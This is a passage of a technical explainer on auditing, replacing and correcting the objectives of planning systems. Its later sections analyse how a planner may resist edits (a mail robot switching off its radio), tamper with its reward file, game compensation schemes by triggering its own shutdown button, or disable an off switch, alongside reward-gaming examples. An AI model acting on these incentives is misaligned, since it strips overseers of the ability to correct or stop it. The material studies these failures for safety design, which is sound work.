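The potential changes the totals but not the difference between them, at this square and every other, so the objective with the potential is at a distance of 0 from the true reward. If the robot can also stand still without penalty and step back from any square but the first, the objective with the fixed bonus is at a distance of about 1.5. On this scale, exact opposites are 2 apart and unrelated functions about 1.4. Yet this bonus worked perfectly for the planner that looked two steps ahead. The distance describes how two objectives rank policies in general, so it can't show that a particular weak planner will do well with a distorted objective.

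Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two reward functions gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. A small distance guarantees a small loss, while a large one means that some policy change is an improvement under one function but does real harm under the other. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for their measure and 0.778 for EPIC.

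The drawback of a STARC distance is that it holds for only one world model. For example, it treats a guaranteed reward of 5 as equal to an even chance of 10 or 0, which is right only while the chance stays even. An auditor has to recalculate the distance whenever engineers replace the model, whereas an EPIC distance remains valid. Estimates from samples can also be far too high. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, instead of 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly, but an auditor could have learned little from either figure alone.

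*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on transitions unlike any in its training data, where a network's output may be meaningless. The distance between two reward functions also doesn't show which one is right, unless the auditor already trusts one of them.

### Splitting a decision into its terms

An auditor may also want to know why a planner chose a particular action. If the reward is a sum of terms, the solver can record how much each term contributes to an action's total value, while still choosing the action with the best total. This is called reward decomposition. Subtracting one action's values from another's, term by term, gives a contrastive explanation of why the planner chose one over the other.

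In the version of the tiger problem that ends with the first door, the best program listens again when one side leads by two sounds, although it is already 97% sure where the tiger is. The breakdown shows why:

| Term | Listen again | Open the door now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 9.21 | 9.70 | −0.49 |
| Tiger | −0.51 | −3.02 | +2.51 |
| Listening | −1.48 | 0 | −1.48 |
| Total | 7.22 | 6.68 | +0.54 |

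Listening reduces the expected loss from the tiger by 2.51, which is more than the loss it adds through penalties and delay. Someone who thinks the program is too cautious can now see that the disagreement is about the loss of 100 assigned to the tiger, or about how accurate the program's listening is.

The same subtraction shows the fault in the corridor. Compared with delivering immediately from square 4, the detour loses 1.85 in extra moves and 0.98 because the delivery comes later, but it gains 3.41 from the bonus, more than both losses combined. An auditor who knows that the bonus was only meant to get the robot to its destination can quickly see that it is making the detour worthwhile instead.

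Some automated designers already use a simpler form of this. Several methods covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show the language model how each term of its reward changed during training, so that it can identify which terms to revise.

The breakdown can accurately describe a calculation that uses wrong numbers. For example, the 2.51 is wrong if the world model overstates how well the program hears. The breakdown also requires a utility function whose terms are added together. When attributes are multiplied instead, as in utility functions without additive independence, there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them. Each breakdown covers only one decision, so the auditor still has to know which decisions to ask about.

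### What reading misses

An objective function can be easy to read and still have a best policy that nobody expected. Knox and colleagues describe the natural idea of rewarding a taxi for the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Even in a one-line formula, this consequence is easy to overlook until someone compares the two taxis.

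*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the published benchmark's hand-written reward, but the only two raters, both authors, judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the training, the paper also tests two policies scripted by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, which few people would call walking, yet both scored about as well as the nine.

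The auditor also has to run the finished system, first in simulation, because the policy can be wrong even if the function is right. The planner may stop its search too early, or a network that compresses the solution may get some cases wrong. A separate objective helps because the auditor can score each test run with the written function. If a bad run scores higher than a good one, the objective is at fault, and if it scores lower, the cause is the search, the world model or bad luck. Only three of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely reported these scores, so readers of the others couldn't tell why the cars crashed.

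The tests need to measure more than a person can see. In one simulated task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that did well on the benchmark pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Force doesn't show up on video, and the raters' judgements of success correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks but only 0.36 on patient-care tasks.

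Random tests need many runs to catch rare failures. Stress tests need fewer because they target situations likely to cause trouble. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests targeting situations the designers didn't have in mind when they chose the reward. The reward is evidence of what they want in the situations they considered, but it may mislead in others.

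It is hard to guess which situations will expose a flaw in the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks driving situations for a designer to examine, so that the designer can correct the reward. In tests with simulated designers, it worked better than picking situations at random or by how hard they looked. One of the most useful situations was a road with only two other cars. It looked easy, but the reward led the car to crash there.

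If the simulator is the planner's own world model, the tests can reveal bad objectives and incomplete searches, but they share every error in the model. Suppose the model puts the chance of breaking the glass cabinet at 0.01 when it is really 0.1. The robot then breaks the glass in about 1% of simulated trips past it, as the planner predicted, but in 10% of real ones. The auditor needs a second simulator built by someone else, or recordings of real events like the encounters that the ACAS X team replayed. Tests of any kind can also miss errors in the objective. In the example with states A, B and C, the program passes every test as long as A is always reachable, and only someone who reads the function will notice that it ranks C above B.

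## Replacing the objective

When an audit finds a fault, someone has to change the reward values. Suppose an engineer thinks the program in the tiger problem takes too many risks, and raises the penalty for opening the tiger's door from 100 to 1,000. Editing the reward file takes seconds, but whether the program then behaves differently depends on which results the system has already computed from the old penalty and stored.

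An online planner that stores no values needs only its next search. In the version of the game that ends when a door opens, opening at a lead of three sounds is now worth 4.48 instead of 9.40, and listening again is worth 6.98. At a lead of four, opening is worth 9.02 and listening 7.93, so the best policy is to wait for a lead of four. It listens 5.7 times per episode on average instead of 4.2, opens the tiger's door once in about 1,030 episodes instead of once in 183, and is worth 1.81 at the start. Even a planner that looks only two steps ahead and counts the rest as zero finds this policy. If the edit comes when one side already leads by three, the program keeps its belief, because the belief never depended on the rewards, and listens again. (This assumes that the world model leaves out future edits, which could give the program reasons to act beforehand.)

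An offline solver has to recompute the whole policy. Until it does, the program keeps opening doors at a lead of three, a policy now worth −0.21. Some of the solver's earlier work may still be usable. Because the edit only lowered a reward, the old upper bounds on the best achievable value still hold. The old lower bounds are no longer valid, and a solver that kept them would report a guaranteed value of 3.77 when no policy can achieve more than 1.81.

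| System | What it has stored | What to do after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Online search that counts later rewards as zero | at most its last plan | search again |
| POMCP, which reuses part of its search tree | average returns, visit counts and belief particles | discard the averages and counts, keep the particles |
| Search with a learned critic at the leaves | estimates of later rewards | retrain the critic |
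| Policy trained on a world model's predictions | a critic and a policy | retrain both |
| Offline solver | a whole policy | solve again |
| Network that compresses a solution, as in ACAS Xu | an approximate copy of the solution | solve again, retrain the network and repeat the checks |

A search that was accurate enough before the swap may also be too noisy afterwards. With the old penalty and a lead of three, averaging 500 simulations gave an estimate of the value of opening with a standard error of 0.36. With the new penalty, the standard error is 3.3, which is larger than the true difference of 2.5 between the values of listening and opening. The engineer may therefore need to run more simulations when increasing the penalty.

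### Stale estimates

Planners that store some values and search for the rest can behave confusingly after a swap, because they mix the old and new objectives. Suppose the program can also walk away at any time with a guaranteed reward of 3. It should never do so under the old penalty, since playing is worth 3.77, but it should walk away immediately under the new one.

If the planner looks one step ahead using the new penalty but keeps the old values as its leaf estimates, it scores listening at 3.77, plays the game and earns 1.81 on average. It even waits for a lead of four before opening a door, so an observer might conclude that the swap had worked. Searching four steps ahead lowers the score for listening only to 3.03. Searching five steps ahead lowers it to 2.66, and the planner walks away.

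Many learning systems store the objective in several places. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes a planner that scores imagined steps with a learned reward predictor, scores everything beyond them with a learned critic, and takes its actions from a trained policy. Replacing only the reward predictor leaves the critic and the policy fitted to the old rewards. An outdated critic can also affect the policy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer, a family of programs that learn a world model and train a policy inside it, updates the policy using the critic's estimates. A critic fitted to the old rewards therefore keeps training the policy towards the old objective.

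A stored policy can also limit which plans the planner considers. In *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen policy for a team of simulated robots or game characters proposes eight plans at a time, and a world model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. This improved on the policy alone by 22% on average. But if an engineer replaced the reward, the planner could still choose only among eight plans from a policy trained for the old task.

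### A test borrowed from neuroscience

Researchers test whether animals act on outdated values by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing somewhere away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, it has worked out that pressing now leads to something it doesn't want, whereas a rat that acts from habit keeps pressing. Related experiments with people use a two-step choice.

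Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a similar test of "local change adaptation" (LoCA) for learning programs. The program moves around a space with an exit at each end. At first, exit 1 gives a reward of 4 and exit 2 gives 2, and the program trains across the whole space until it has learned to head for exit 1 from most places. The reward at exit 1 then drops to 1. The program isn't told about the change, and it now trains only in a small zone around exit 1, which it can leave only through that exit. From most places it should now head for exit 2, but it has seen nothing outside the zone since the change.

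In the original version, the program then trains everywhere again, and its score, the LoCA regret, reflects how much training it needs before it reliably heads for exit 2. On a small grid, a planner that learned a table of transitions and rewards, and solved it again at every step, scored a perfect 0, even when set to learn ten times more slowly. Sarsa, a standard learner without a world model, scored about 14,900 training steps.

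The researchers also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games. The task was to get an underpowered car up a hill, and lower scores were better. MuZero's best score was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which learns without a model. A good planner should score 0. PlaNet, which searches for actions in a learned latent model, couldn't learn the task in the first place, so it got no score.

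*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test to pass or fail. A program passes if it performs almost optimally from everywhere while still training only in the zone. PlaNet and DreamerV2 had to steer a simulated arm to one of two targets using camera images. Both learned the first task well but failed after the change.

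### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues also compared three simple programs on a grid, each of which learned a table of transitions and rewards and planned with it. The programs did equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That program updated the stored value of a random state at every step. The second differed only in that it updated the value of the current state instead. The third also updated random states, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one. After the change, the two that failed mostly moved back and forth, earning nothing. Sarsa did better than either by continuing to walk to exit 1 for its reward of 1.

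From these and the larger experiments, Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure:

- The planner updates stored values only for the states the program is currently visiting, so values elsewhere stay old.
- The model's predictions depend on the old policy. A two-step prediction, for example, assumes that the program will choose its second action as it used to.
- The program keeps training on old experience, which contains the old rewards.
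- If the program discards its old experience, its neural network forgets the rewards in places it no longer visits.

The second cause is easy to miss because it can speed up learning while the objective stays the same. In tests by van Seijen and colleagues, a model that predicted five steps ahead learned a single task faster than one that predicted one step ahead. But after the objective changed, its regret was about 34,800, compared with 1,700 for the one-step model.

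Fixing one of the last two causes can make the other worse. When DreamerV2 kept all its old experience, it overestimated the reward at exit 1. When the researchers cleared this experience at the moment of the change, it learned the correct reward there, but its predictions everywhere else were wrong.

A planner with a hand-written objective avoids the last two problems, at least for rewards. It doesn't have to learn the new reward from experience, because the engineer supplies a function that is correct everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues mention that one family of planners, PETS, receives the true reward function, and they count this as a limitation compared with methods that learn it, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to swap objectives. The first two problems can still affect any planner that stores values or uses a policy-dependent model, and the last two return if engineers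 fit a network to copy the written reward.

### Repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, describe a program that, when new experience arrives, deletes old experience only from nearby states. It first trains a network to estimate which states are near each other, meaning that the program can get from one to the other in few actions. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed the test with this change. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target, while the version that kept all its experience predicted about 2.5. On the car task, another program passed with about 30,000 stored samples, whereas the usual method had failed with 4.5 million.

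Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that exploration was easy in these tasks and that the arm could reach its target in about 25 actions. Tasks that need longer plans might expose weaknesses in the planning as well.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead divides the reward predictor into parts. The program groups states by their rewards and gives each group its own small output network. In these tests it always found three groups, one for each of the two rewarding places and one for everywhere else. When a reward looks anomalous, the program deletes the old samples for that group, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's network. This adapted faster than local forgetting, including in harder versions with noisy rewards or slippery ground, and took about as much memory and time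 as the ordinary program. The division suits a world with two rewarding places, but might be harder to find where rewards vary continuously.

### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have published a LoCA result for a system from 2025 or 2026, and much of the recent work on adaptation changes the world instead of the reward. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), for example, describes a program that discards old experience when its predictions of the dynamics suddenly get worse. Changing only the reward would probably not trigger this, because the dynamics stay the same. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in its dynamics, and leaves changes of reward to future work.

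Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the stored policy is often the part that fails. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all its experience. Afterwards, the reward predictor and critic still rated the old tasks correctly, but in all three runs the policy had lost its skill at one of them. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the policy on imagined experience. The usual training method didn't restore the skill in any run, but training the policy to copy the best quarter of its own imagined attempts restored it in all three. These are small tasks, and the program was returning to an old objective, not receiving a new one.

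*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a real robot arm, which infers its reward from demonstrations and plans with that reward. After the arm had learned to push a block or to pick up and place an object, it received new demonstrations of the same task in a different direction. The table gives success rates at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs.

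| | Pushing, after the old task | Pushing, from scratch | Placing, after the old task | Placing, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With online planning | 90% | 88% | 94% | 53% |
| Policy alone | 14% | 53% | 16% | 12% |

With planning, earlier training helped with placing and did no harm in pushing. Without planning, the arm learned the new push much better from scratch than after earlier training, which suggests that what it had learned for the old direction interfered. Both versions kept the same kinds of learned parts from the old task, so planning seems to explain the difference.

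In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they want in a program that learns throughout its life. One is the ability to revise how it trades off delays, risks and competing objectives as priorities change. They know of no published evaluation in which a single program has all ten.

### Learning a model before the reward exists

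Replacing the objective takes little extra work only if the world model is accurate wherever the program might go to pursue the new objective. A delivery robot that has never entered the basement can't make good plans for a new task there. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues described reward-free exploration, a way for a program to prepare for any reward function.

The program first explores without a reward. For each state, it learns a policy that reaches that state as often as possible, ignoring states that are almost impossible to reach. It then acts on a random mixture of these policies and records what happens. Later, when someone supplies a reward function, a planner fits a model to the records and solves it. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of exploratory episodes needed grows roughly as

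S²A / ε²

multiplied by a polynomial in H and some logarithmic factors. With high probability, the planner can then find a policy within ε of the optimum for every possible reward function, without further exploration. Learning for one known reward takes a number of episodes proportional to S instead of S². For the office robot's 400 states, preparing for every reward could therefore take around 400 times as much exploration. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the S².

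The guarantee assumes that the program can observe the state and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. An engineer who makes the largest penalty ten times as big has to scale all the rewards down to fit that range, so an error of ε represents ten times as many points on the original scale. Restoring the old accuracy takes about 100 times as many episodes. A bigger penalty can therefore make a model inadequate even though the world hasn't changed. States that the program ignored because it could hardly ever reach them may also matter now.

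### Storing counts instead of values

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016, make stored values easier to update. The designer first chooses features φ, which are numbers that describe what happens in a step, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = w · φ. The program then stores the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π:

ψ_π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

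where the program starts in state s, takes action a and then follows π. The value of the action is simply

Q_π(s, a) = w · ψ_π(s, a)

so new weights give the new value without further simulation. In the tiger problem, the features could record whether the program gets the prize, meets the tiger or listens. The table shows the totals for the old policy of waiting for a lead of three.

| Feature | Discounted total | Old weight | Old value | New weight | New value |
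|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 0.804 | 10 | 8.04 | 10 | 8.04 |
| Tiger | 0.00442 | −100 | −0.44 | −1,000 | −4.42 |
| Listening | 3.83 | −1 | −3.83 | −1 | −3.83 |
| Total | | | 3.77 | | −0.21 |

The program can also use these totals to improve on the old policy. For each action, it calculates the value of taking that action once and then following the old policy, and it picks the action with the highest value. At a lead of three, listening once more is worth 6.64 and opening is worth 4.48, so the program listens. At a lead of four, it opens. In this example, the program finds the new optimal policy without solving the problem again. If it has stored totals for several policies, it can score each action by its highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, provided the totals are exact. It may not be optimal,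 and it will often be poor if the new weights are very different from any that the stored policies were trained for.

The method works only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. For example, the engineer couldn't use the stored totals to penalize slow decisions more steeply after the third round of listening, because the totals don't record the round in which each act of listening occurred. The totals also depend on the world model and the discount factor, so changing either requires recomputing them.

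### Goals supplied while the system runs

Some planners don't store values. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that tasks in the same world can share a model of its dynamics even if their rewards differ, but can't share value functions or policies, which depend on the reward. Their program keeps updating one such model, takes its reward function from outside and searches for actions with the cross-entropy method. In their tests, it learned new tasks without forgetting old ones and did better than programs with deep world models. The planner starts each search from the previous plan, so an engineer who wants to replace the objective completely should clear that plan too. Latent-space planners that take a goal at test time, such as *AdaJEPA* (2026), have the same advantage.

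The user may not need to write the objective function. In 2023, Wenhao Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model translate ordinary instructions into rewards for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand. The language model first described the requested motion in more detail, then wrote code that set the targets and weights of reward terms. A model-predictive controller immediately planned with them, and the user could watch and ask for corrections. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which the language model had to combine ready-made skills.

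Language models can also write reward functions for learners, but each new function then needs a training run before anyone can see its effect. Eureka, another system from 2023, worked this way, as do the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. In the Eureka paper, the system's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. With a planner, the wait is only one search, which also leaves people less time to notice that the language model misunderstood the request.

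### Who can make the swap

Anyone with write access to the objective can easily replace it, including an intruder. If an intruder lowers the tiger's penalty from 1,000 to 0, the planner responds as quickly and completely as it did to the engineer's change. To redirect a system that runs only a trained policy, the intruder would have to train a new policy or already have a suitable one to install.

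Language interfaces widen access to the objective further, because anyone whose instructions reach the language model can in effect write part of it. The operator can limit this by letting the model set only certain terms and by keeping the penalties for harm in a file the model cannot edit. Since a large reward can still outweigh a fixed penalty, the operator also has to cap the weights the model sets or replace the penalties with hard limits.

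## Correcting the objective of a running system

When the engineer raised the penalty for opening the tiger's door mid-game, the program listened again. It had done nothing beforehand to prevent the edit, because its world model contained no engineer and no reward file. Such a planner may still obstruct an edit by accident, for example by driving out of radio range to fetch a parcel. But it never scores a plan higher for preventing an edit, because it can't predict edits.

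Some world models predict edits to the objective. A designer may include maintenance visits so that a robot can plan around them, or a model may learn to predict the visits from recordings. The planner can then compare plans that allow the edit with plans that prevent it.

### Why a planner may prevent an edit

Suppose a mail robot's objective gives 1 point per letter, and it can deliver 10 letters in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. At noon there is a 0.8 chance that an engineer will send it a new objective by radio, after which it will deliver only coffee. The robot can switch its radio off in the morning, but this takes as long as delivering two letters. The decision tree has two branches:

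- Leave the radio on. If the edit arrives (0.8), the day's total is 10 letters. If it doesn't (0.2), the total is 20. The expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.
- Switch the radio off. The robot delivers 8 letters in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, for a score of 18.

The planner switches the radio off because its objective gives no value to an afternoon of coffee. It doesn't need a drive for self-preservation to do this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it doesn't help if the program knows its designers meant to give it a different objective, because the change still scores badly under the objective it has.

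The incentive to switch the radio off depends on how far ahead the planner looks and how many letters it expects to deliver after the edit. A planner that looks only as far as noon leaves the radio on. A planner that expects to deliver 9 letters in the afternoon under the new objective also leaves it on, because the edit then reduces deliveries by 0.8 letters on average and switching the radio off reduces them by 2.

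Soares and colleagues study a simple correction, a shutdown button. They want a program that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only machines that shut down the same way, and otherwise pursues its normal objective. Today's simple programs meet these requirements easily because they can't consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. For more capable programs, they advise against adding penalties for deception, because a program with a reason to deceive would still search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

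### Scoring the future with the present objective

A program that maximises the reward it will actually receive has another option, which is to edit the reward file itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the content of the reward file at that time. Changing the file to give higher numbers raises this sum. Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea the paper credits to Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the file in use when the program makes its decision at time k:

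Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The planner now gains nothing by inflating tomorrow's rewards, but it also has to predict its own later actions. If it accounts for the coming change, it assumes that those actions will serve whatever objective is in the file by then. The mail robot that switches off its radio plans this way. If the robot instead ignores the change, it assumes that its later actions will keep serving the present objective. It expects to deliver 20 letters with the radio on and 18 with it off, so it leaves the radio on and the engineer can make the edit. An ordinary Bellman backup also ignores the change, because it picks the best later actions under a single fixed R.

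Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward file mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the file corrected by walking past the user, or change its numbers directly by stepping on certain squares.

| What the program maximises | What it does in the grid | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
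| The reward it will receive | makes rocks and diamonds both count +1 and collects both | control over what the reward measures |
| The present objective, expecting the change | avoids the user and collects rocks | the ability to correct the file |
| The present objective, ignoring the change | lets the user correct the file and collects diamonds | protection of the file, and preparation for the change |

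A program that ignores possible changes to its objective may undo its own work. For example, it might spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon clearing them out to make room for diamonds. A program that expects changes avoids this waste by resisting them, which is useful if the most likely change is an accident.

These results hold only if the reward file affects the world solely through the program's actions. If other people can read the file and will cooperate only with a robot whose objective they like, the robot has an incentive to change the file to please them. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the file's contents. For the program that expects changes, the user's edits must reveal nothing useful about the world. Otherwise, the program may have an incentive to provoke an edit.

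Updating the world model can create the same conflict when the objective scores beliefs or latents. The old model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and the new one as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour, so a planner that anticipates the update may have a reason to protect its old world model.

Even a planner that ignores changes to its objective will avoid being switched off if its world model correctly predicts that a robot without power delivers no letters. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) therefore had programs plan as if interruptions would not affect their later behaviour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes this as making programs indifferent to interruption, and calls another option "ignorance". Programs built that way behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. With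 either approach, a robot has no reason to avoid jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished.

### Compensating the planner

A designer could instead let the planner foresee the edit and add a bonus to its score to compensate. If the mail robot gets a fixed bonus of B points whenever the edit arrives, leaving the radio on scores 12 + 0.8B, which beats the 18 for switching it off if B is above 7.5. But suppose the robot can also make sure that the engineer comes by blocking a corridor, which means delivering one fewer letter. This scores 9 + B, which is the best option once B is above 15. A bonus between 7.5 and 15 keeps the radio on and the corridor clear today, but if the afternoon's post grows to 40 letters, the bonus has to be above 37.5 to keep the radio on.

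Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting the payment automatically, so that the program expects the same utility whether or not a chosen event occurs. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the program takes an action a, people press the button or don't, and the program acts again. Its utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

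Here U_N is the normal objective and U_S is the one that rewards shutting down. The compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The first part adds the program's expected utility without the press, and the second subtracts its expected utility with the press. Since f depends only on the first action, it doesn't affect what the program does after the press, when it follows U_S.

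If the mail robot leaves its radio on, an unedited day is worth 20 letters and an edited one is worth 10, so the compensation is 10. With it, both outcomes score 20, compared with 18 for switching the radio off. Soares and colleagues prove that such a program won't give up any U_N to change the probability of a press.

That also means the robot won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose switching off the radio saves enough battery to deliver one extra letter, instead of losing two. Switching it off then scores 21 and leaving it on scores 20, so the robot switches it off. Soares and colleagues describe a program that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The program would not accept even a trivial delay to make the machines respond to the shutdown button, however dangerous it would be if they didn't.

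Another failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the program on heads and 0 on tails. If the program only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The compensation for a press is based on that value, so the program expects 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. A program that can't reach its button might get the same result by doing damage after bad news so that people press the button.

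Armstrong had recommended tying the compensation to an event whose probability stays constant, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement. Nobody can ensure a constant probability for a button that people decide whether to press. He also warned that a program able to rewrite itself might remove the compensation.

Later proposals try to meet more of the requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates, and extends it to cover new agents the program creates. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2025 proposal by Nayebi ranks utilities in strict order of priority, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because a program whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

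### The written reward as evidence

All of these designs treat the objective in the file as final until someone changes it, whereas inverse reward design treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the method, assume that designers choose a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The program is given those environments and uses them to infer from the written function which functions the designer might have meant.

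Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. The probability of the candidate is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability, and φ̃ is the total of each feature, such as steps on grass, that the robot collects in the training environment when it plans with w̃. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the functions the designer could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more probable if the written function produces behaviour that scores higher under that candidate than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

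Suppose the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. No written function could have led the robot onto lava there, so the weight on lava makes no difference to the exponential or to Z. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, and a weight of 0 for lava in the file doesn't count as evidence that the designer is indifferent to lava.

Knowing that the weight is uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot off the lava. If crossing an unfamiliar patch saves 5 points, and the patch's true weight is equally likely to be −50 or +50, the average score for crossing is 5, so a planner that maximizes the average crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of a set of weights sampled from the posterior. Crossing then scores −45, and the robot goes round. The same rule would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable,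 such as a pot of gold.

In the experiment, the training grid maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. In the easier conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers per square, and the designer's reward was fitted only to examples of grass, dirt and targets. The robot that inferred the reward entered lava less often than one that took the written function literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because it headed for targets that both sensors indicated. Both robots did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

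Calculating the posterior requires solving planning problems repeatedly, which limits the method to small environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's part easier by letting them write a separate reward for each training environment. The program then combines these rewards into one posterior. This assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, which may not hold if the designer forgets to account for lava in every environment.

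### The objective as a hidden state

A written reward is one kind of evidence about what people want. In an assistance game, the program also learns from what they do while it is running, including whether they try to stop it. *The Oversight Game* credits the idea to two groups working independently, Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016.

The person's preferences become a parameter θ that the person knows and the program doesn't. Once the designer specifies how a person with preferences θ would act, the game becomes a POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), the transitions leave θ unchanged, the person's actions are observations, and the reward is R(s, a, θ). The program asks or waits because it doesn't know which outcome the person likes, just as the program in the tiger problem listens because it doesn't know which door is safe. The formula for updating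 beliefs still doesn't include the reward, although some of the beliefs are now about the reward.

Such problems are hard to solve because θ can take so many values. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system, as the first scalable approach. The system helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### The off-switch calculation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a minimal assistance game to study when a program would let people switch it off. The program can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let an overseer decide.

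Suppose the program believes the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A reliable overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer makes the wrong choice one time in five, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

which is still better than acting or switching off.

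| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a reliable overseer | Defer to one who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the reliable overseer, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this whatever the program believes, and compare it with the theorem that free information never has negative value. With the fallible overseer, the program defers only if its probability that the action is good lies between 1/3 and 8/9. Above 8/9 it acts without asking, and a program certain that the action is worth +10 would lose 2 by deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of imperfect human judgement. In each model, a program without uncertainty disables its off switch.

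The overseer's choice also has to depend on whether the action is good. If the switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, waiting for it would tell the program nothing. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · Pr(override)

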